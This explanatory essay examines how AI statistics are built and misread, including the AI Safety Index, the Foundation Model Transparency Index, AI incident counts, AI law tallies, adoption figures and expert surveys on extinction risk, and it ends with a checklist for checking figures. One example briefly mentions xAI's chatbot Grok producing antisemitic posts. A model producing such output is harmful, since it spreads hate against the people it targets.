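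An index also reflects its makers' opinions about what companies should do. Another Information Sharing indicator is whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that thinks this is a bad policy can lose marks for saying so. The institute acknowledges that its experts' backgrounds shape their judgments. A panel that considered extinction from AI very unlikely would presumably have given higher grades for Existential Safety, where no company got more than a D+.

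### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves less to the grader's judgment. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to measure how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 indicators worth one point each.

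The indicators have no explicit weights, but topics with more indicators count for more. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its training data and only three concern accountability, such as protection for whistleblowers, so data acquisition counts four times as much.

Two members of the team independently scored every indicator for each of 13 companies. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team then sent the draft scores to the companies, which could correct mistakes or disclose more. This step raised the average score by almost ten points. Publishing the rate of agreement lets readers judge how consistent the scoring was, which they can't do for the AI Safety Index. Two scorers can still agree and both be wrong, particularly if neither found the right document.

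Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the team had to search for information on the other six. The team also had an AI agent do the search. The agent found relevant information that the people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and it missed information that they had found on an average of eight indicators. A low score can therefore mean that a company disclosed little, or that nobody found what it had disclosed.

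IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, summarises this as "AI companies grew less transparent this year." But only nine of the 100 indicators were the same in both editions, and 55 were new. Wan and colleagues also made some of the others stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

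The set of companies had changed too, and half as many wrote their own reports as in 2024. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. But the 17-point drop doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. A fairer comparison would use only the companies in both editions and the nine unchanged indicators, though nine are too few to show much about transparency as a whole.

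### Disclosing a practice and behaving safely

Graders who rely on public evidence will probably rate a company that publishes a detailed account of feeble tests higher than one that tests its models thoroughly and publishes nothing. The Future of Life Institute says it finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify what companies tell it, and has to assume that their official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, an important part of safety, because they rarely reveal what they spend on this protection.

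Disclosure can even count against a company. OpenAI was the only one of the nine to explain how its outside safety testing related to its own use of new models. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute criticises it for this in its report. The other eight, which gave no such explanation, may have done the same or worse.

The transparency index avoids this problem by measuring only disclosure. A company gets the same point for reporting high carbon emissions as for reporting low ones. IBM's score of 95 is therefore evidence that the company is open, but it is almost no help in judging whether its models are safe.

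A company's written policies may not match what it does, and the same is true of executives' descriptions of their own companies' governance. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but noted that Meta had enforced an agreement that stopped a person from criticising the company. The graders knew about the enforcement only because it had become public.

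### What a published ranking can change

These indices can be defended even if their scores are inexact. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a two-page summary, argues that competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, and that comparing them publicly puts pressure on them to prioritize safety.

There is some evidence that scoring companies on transparency leads them to disclose more. In the 2024 transparency index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. The newly published information is useful even to readers who ignore the scores.

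Published methods also let critics find mistakes. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the companies' questionnaire answers, so anyone who dislikes a grade can check the material behind it. A contributor to *Responsible AI* (2024), a report on the index from the Global Center on AI Governance, had once built an index and compared all such methods to "the famous sausage factory". The contributor still praised this one because anyone could inspect and criticise it.

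The pressure has limits, however. The number of companies that wrote reports for the transparency index fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they received no score. Five of the largest developers ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think this is because big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The Future of Life Institute had been publicly grading Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but found that they had still weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

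### Why recorded incidents rise

The AI Index also reports that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. People submit cases, mostly from news reports, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for the case to qualify.

A count of reported incidents doesn't measure the amount of harm, because one entry can describe a single bad answer or a large fraud. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok, and scams in which criminals used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans to send money.

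The number of recorded incidents is roughly

*N* × *h* × *r*,

where *N* is how often people use AI, *h* is the number of harmful events per use, and *r* is the share of those events that reach the database. From 2024 to 2025 the total grew by 55%. If use had grown by 30% and the share recorded by 20%, the total would have grown by 56% (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56) with no change in how dangerous each use was. There would still have been 30% more harmful events, so the rise wouldn't be meaningless, but it would be a poor measure of whether AI systems were becoming less safe.

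The share of incidents recorded can change for many reasons. Journalists write more about AI when readers are interested in it, and volunteers may submit more cases. The database covers English-language media best, so harm in non-English-speaking countries often goes unrecorded. Its editors also keep adding old cases, so the total for a past year can rise long after that year ends.

Automated collection gives a much higher count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically searches news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. The monitor finds about as many incidents in a month as the database's editors record in a year.

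Both series are rising steeply, so the increase is unlikely to come from one team's working habits. But both rely on the news, so the increase could reflect more harm, more coverage or both. A survey of organisations by the AI Index and McKinsey offers a partial check. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported at least one AI incident, but among those organisations the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey has the usual weaknesses of executive surveys, but it suggests a more mixed trend than the news counts do.

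Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) explains in its chapter on responsible AI how the database collects cases. The list of main findings at the front omits this explanation and gives the rise to 362 under a heading that describes incidents as "rising sharply". Someone who reads only the list could easily mistake the count for a measurement of harm.

### What counts as an AI law

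For its 2025 edition, the AI Index searched the laws of 114 countries for the term "artificial intelligence". According to Our World in Data's *National strategies on artificial intelligence*, a law counted if a national legislature had passed it and the term appeared, in the local language, anywhere in its title or text. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 204 such laws from 2016 to 2024.

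The 2026 edition covers only the G20 group of large economies and uses data from another organisation, Digital Policy Alert. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), that organisation searches legislative websites automatically for several terms, including "machine learning", then uses AI to analyse the texts and people to check the results. The new totals, from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), are often very different:

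| Country | Laws from 2016 to 2024 (2025 edition) | Laws from 2016 to 2025 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

A running total can't fall when you add a year unless the method has changed, so the drop of 15 laws in Russia's total reflects a change in method, not repeals. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that the new numbers may differ from the old ones, but a reader who saw only the two charts might conclude that Russia had lost interest in regulating AI.

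Neither method measures how much a law does. One French law in the 2025 edition mainly concerns online piracy and broadcasting regulation, and mentions AI as a tool the regulator may use, but it still adds one to France's total. South Korea's framework law, which sets national policy for the whole field of AI, also counts once, as does a huge American defence budget bill with many sections on AI. The EU's AI Act, probably the most important AI law in Europe, seems to fall outside the 2025 definition because no national parliament passed it.

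The count for American states has the same problem. It rose from fewer than ten laws in 2020 to 150 in 2025, but it includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would leave out a law on "automated decisions" that never used the phrase. Laws that restrict governments count the same as laws that restrict companies. Montana's 2025 law protects people's right to use computers and AI, and makes it harder for the state to limit that use. Texas passed a law, also in 2025, that bans certain harmful uses of AI, after legislators had removed most of the duties that an earlier draft placed on businesses.

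The counts are reasonable evidence that legislators are paying more attention to AI, but Stanford HAI says that "volume is also not a measure of significance". Whether the laws have any force depends on whom they bind, when their duties begin, and how often anyone investigates or fines an offender. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, and it entered the count that year. Legislators later postponed its main deadlines to mid-2026, so it counted as an AI law for about two years before companies were due to comply.

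## How to check a published figure

Most figures in Stanford's AI Index come from other sources. For example, it takes its incident count from one outside database and its latest list of laws from another. Anyone checking a number attributed to the Index therefore usually has to trace it back at least one more step.

### Where compilation reports get their numbers

A small staff at Stanford writes the Index under a steering committee of academics and people from companies such as Anthropic, Google and Salesforce. Outside companies supply much of the data, including investment figures from the analytics firm Quid, job advertisements from Lightcast, hiring data from LinkedIn and McKinsey's survey of companies. Four of the people Stanford HAI thanks for McKinsey's data are also listed as contributors to the economy chapter. They know the survey well but are probably less critical of it than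 outsiders would be.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes its suppliers' methods in an appendix, and warns in its economy chapter that survey results like McKinsey's are self-reported and "should be viewed as directional rather than comprehensive". But the first item in the report's list of main takeaways includes the words "Organizational adoption reached 88%" without the warning or McKinsey's name. Most people who quote the Index probably read no further than that list.

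The International AI Safety Report, the other often-cited compilation, mainly reviews published research. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the series. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The panel advises the chair, Yoshua Bengio, but the experts have full discretion over the content. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* require the report to acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

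This kind of review should catch a misread paper or a missing side of an argument, but it is less likely to catch a flaw in how a survey found its respondents. BISI's think tank summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), counts 1,451 references in the report's 220 pages, too many for anyone to have re-examined them all in detail.

### Where 53% and 28.3% come from

One of the AI Index's main takeaways is that generative AI "reached 53% population adoption within three years". The same paragraph ranks the United States 24th in the world, at 28.3%. A reader could easily assume, wrongly, that 53% is the world figure and that Americans are far behind. A post on SmarterX's company blog (2026) makes the first of these mistakes, calling the 53% "global population adoption".

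Both figures describe Americans. A footnote to the chart behind the 53% leads to the Real-Time Population Survey, Bick and colleagues' online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The figure combines the survey's 2025 rounds. It can't be a world figure, because Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts adoption among the world's working-age population at 16.3% before the first quarter of 2026.

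The 28.3% is Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025. Stanford HAI introduces the country comparison as "survey-based estimates", but Microsoft didn't conduct a survey. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that they start with anonymised usage data from Microsoft's products, then adjust for device access and phone use to estimate the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI.

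The two figures therefore measure nearly the same quantity, the share of working-age Americans who use generative AI, but in very different ways. Microsoft's age range starts at 15 instead of 18, which adds three years to a span of about 50. Even if nobody aged 15 to 17 used AI, including them would lower the survey's 53% only to about 50%.

Differences in method must explain most of the other 20 points or so. The survey's opt-in panel may include too many people who like technology. Microsoft has to infer what happens on devices it can't observe, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one company's data may bias the results. Neither figure is accurate enough to show how wrong the other is.

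Each figure can still be compared with others from the same source. Microsoft's figures can be used to rank countries, though a country where few people use its products may be harder to estimate. The survey's figures can be used to track growth in the United States. Mixing the two sources gives meaningless results. For example, putting the survey's 53% into Microsoft's table for late 2025 would move the United States from 24th to third.

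The Index also has ordinary mistakes. Its economy chapter puts the United Arab Emirates at 54% in one list and 64% in a chart, and gives the share of organisations using generative AI as 70% in the highlights and 79% in the text. The 54% is probably a typing error, because the main takeaways also give 64%.

A good label would prevent most of this confusion. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) presents the same Microsoft data with a two-sentence label that gives the age range and the period, and explains that the figures are estimates scaled up from use on Microsoft platforms.

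### "Half of AI researchers"

People often repeat that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI), which contains two results it could be based on.

On the five-outcome question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction was only an example of what that answer covered. A quarter of respondents gave the outcome a 0% chance, which people who quote the 48% rarely mention.

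The other is a question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more. The survey had 738 respondents, but its public data contain only 162 answers to this question. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

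ESPAI shows each version of a question to only some respondents, so the small number of answers doesn't mean that many people refused. The more serious problem is that a similar question, about AI advances causing the same outcomes by any route, got 149 answers and a median of 5%. Someone who quotes only the question about control is reporting the higher of the two results.

An accurate version would be: "In a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, for example through extinction. The response rate was 17%." The share fell to 38% in 2023, so the 2022 figure is out of date.

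Medians are also easy to misread. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* mislabels the 5% median in the 2023 results as a "mean prediction". The mean on the broadest extinction question was 16.2%, so the error made researchers sound less worried than they were.

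IFLScience also quotes the survey team as saying that up to 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance. Elsewhere the team says "at least" 10%. You can tell that "at least" is correct without seeing the data, because the median was exactly 10%. If more than half of the respondents had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. The difference matters because so many people answer with round numbers.

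### From respondents to workers

McKinsey's adoption figures are shares of respondents, not of organisations. In the text of its economy chapter, Stanford HAI correctly describes the 2025 result as 88% of respondents, but in the chapter's highlights it writes 88% of "surveyed organizations".

The Foundation for American Innovation relabeled the previous year's respondents as "workers surveyed" when it advised the US Census Bureau on one of the bureau's own business surveys. It wrote that 78% of them said their employers used AI in at least one business function. This wording is better in one respect than the Index's highlight, because it makes clear that individuals answered on behalf of their employers.

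The next person to shorten the sentence could easily drop "said their employers" and write that 78% of workers use AI. That would be nearly double the 41% that Bick and colleagues found in November 2025. Each writer makes only a small change, so the error is easiest to see when you compare the last version with the original.

### Nine steps

This order puts the quickest checks first, and many bad figures fail by the third step.

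1. Find the original. Follow the links and footnotes until you reach whoever collected the data.
2. State the population and the unit counted. A percentage can be a share of firms, workers, respondents or chat messages, or it can be one person's probability.
3. Read the question, including its definitions, examples and time period.
4. Find out who was invited and who answered. If only part of the sample saw the question, use the number who answered that question.
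5. Look for weighting, and think about which differences it can't correct.
6. Look for the pooling rule. For a forecast, this is usually a mean or a median.
7. Check whether the series changed its wording, sample or time period.
8. Look for a second source of another kind, such as payment records to compare with a survey.
9. Restate the claim in one accurate sentence.

Usage data involve no questions or invitations, so step 3 is to find out what counts as use, and step 4 is to find out whose devices or accounts the data cover.

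### Checking an adoption claim

MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (September 2026) reported on Microsoft's figures for the second quarter. The headline suggests that Americans had stopped taking up AI.

News summaries are a poor substitute for the original, Microsoft's quarterly Global AI Diffusion report. *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives AI adoption in the United Arab Emirates as 70.1% for the second quarter of 2026. *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026), from the Thai news agency InfoQuest, gives 73.3%. Microsoft's announcement for the first quarter also has 70.1%, so IT之家 seems to have copied the first-quarter figure. Its headline also gives the growth in world adoption as 1%, but the rise from 17.8% to 18.8% is one percentage point, or 5.6%.

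The population is people aged 15 to 64 in 147 economies, and the unit is a person. Someone counts as a user if they used a generative AI product during the period, so a single use in three months seems to be enough. The data come from Microsoft's own products, so nobody was invited to take part. Microsoft adjusts the data for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. These adjustments can't correct for any difference in interest in AI between Microsoft's customers and people with similar access who use other companies' products.

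The American figure is a single estimate, so the method of combining countries affects only the world total. IT之家 reports 28.8% for the richer "Global North" and 16.2% for the "Global South". These average to the world total of 18.8% only if the North has about a fifth of the weight, which suggests that Microsoft weights countries by population instead of counting each country equally.

Microsoft's estimates for the United States, from the Index and the later reports, are:

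| Period | Share of Americans aged 15 to 64 | World rank |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 23rd |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 24th |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 21st |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | 21st |

The series switched from half-years to quarters in 2026. A shorter period gives people less time to use AI at least once, so the change may have hidden some growth between the second and third rows. It doesn't affect the comparison between the last two rows. American use rose by 1.7 points, or 5.4%, almost the same growth rate as worldwide, but the country's rank didn't change.

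The Real-Time Population Survey, a different kind of source, found that overall use of generative AI among American adults rose from 48% to 56% over about a year to early 2026, a relative increase of 17%. Microsoft's estimate grew by 19% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The two sources report very different levels of use, but both show growth.

The corrected sentence is "Microsoft estimates from its own usage data that 33.0% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 31.3% in the first, while the country's world rank stayed at 21st."

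### Checking an expert forecast

Also in September 2026, the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that "AI researchers" had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade.

The number behind this came from a post by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he put the odds of human extinction in the next decade at over 10%. This is one person's probability estimate, not a share of researchers. "Non-zero" also leaves out most of the information, since it would cover one chance in a billion.

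There was no survey question, so Hubinger chose the wording. The estimate covered only extinction within ten years, which is narrower than any of ESPAI's questions. Nobody drew a sample, and people who post their estimates of doom may differ a lot from colleagues who don't. Anthropic was also weeks from selling shares to the public. Axios reports that some people saw the post as marketing and others as a blunder, so it isn't clear whether a commercial motive would have raised or lowered the estimate.

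The figure comes from one forecaster, so there is nothing to weight or pool. Axios also lists other estimates, including 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Averaging them would be a mistake, because they come from a few famous people and Axios gives no deadline for Hinton's or Musk's. For the same reasons, they can't be used as earlier points in a series to show whether experts have become more worried.

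Surveys and panels are the second source. In ESPAI 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Hubinger's figure is at least twice the ESPAI median, though it covers a tenth of the time and a narrower outcome. These older forecasts could also be wrong, but they show that Hubinger's view wasn't typical of researchers at the time.

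The corrected sentence reads, "In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, well above the typical answer in earlier surveys of AI researchers."

### What a survey should disclose

These checks are much faster when the publisher has printed the necessary facts. The code of ethics of AAPOR, the American association of survey researchers, lists what to release with any survey result. The list includes who paid for the survey and who ran it, the exact questions, the population, how the surveyors found people, the dates, the sample size, the weighting, the steps taken to ensure quality, and the main limitations. If someone asks, surveyors should also supply the details needed to calculate a response rate.

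The table compares AI Impacts' page on the 2022 ESPAI with the method note for McKinsey's 2025 survey, which Stanford HAI includes in its appendix:

| Disclosure | ESPAI 2022 | McKinsey 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact questions | Yes | No |
| Population | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 | Not defined |
| How the team found people | Emailed a random subset of the authors | Not stated |
| Dates | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 25 June to 29 July 2025 |
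| Sample size | 738, with no count for each extinction question | 1,993 |
| Weighting | None mentioned | By each country's share of world GDP |
| Response rate | 17% of about 4,271 people | Not stated |

McKinsey's weights are meant to adjust for differences in response rates, so the company must have some idea of those rates and could easily publish them.

AI Impacts disclosed far more, but left gaps on its page. It thanked a funder that went bankrupt before paying, without naming whoever did pay, and said only that "a subset" of participants saw each extinction question. It later conceded that its terse description of the 2022 survey may have contributed to misunderstandings. But it had published the anonymised answers, so readers could count the 162 themselves.

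AAPOR wrote its list for surveys in general, so the publisher of a forecast should also give the pooling rule, the spread of individual answers and any resolution criteria. The publisher of an estimate from usage data should define a user, list the products covered and give the size of each adjustment. If Microsoft published its American figure before and after scaling, readers could see how much of the 33.0% it had observed and how much it had inferred.
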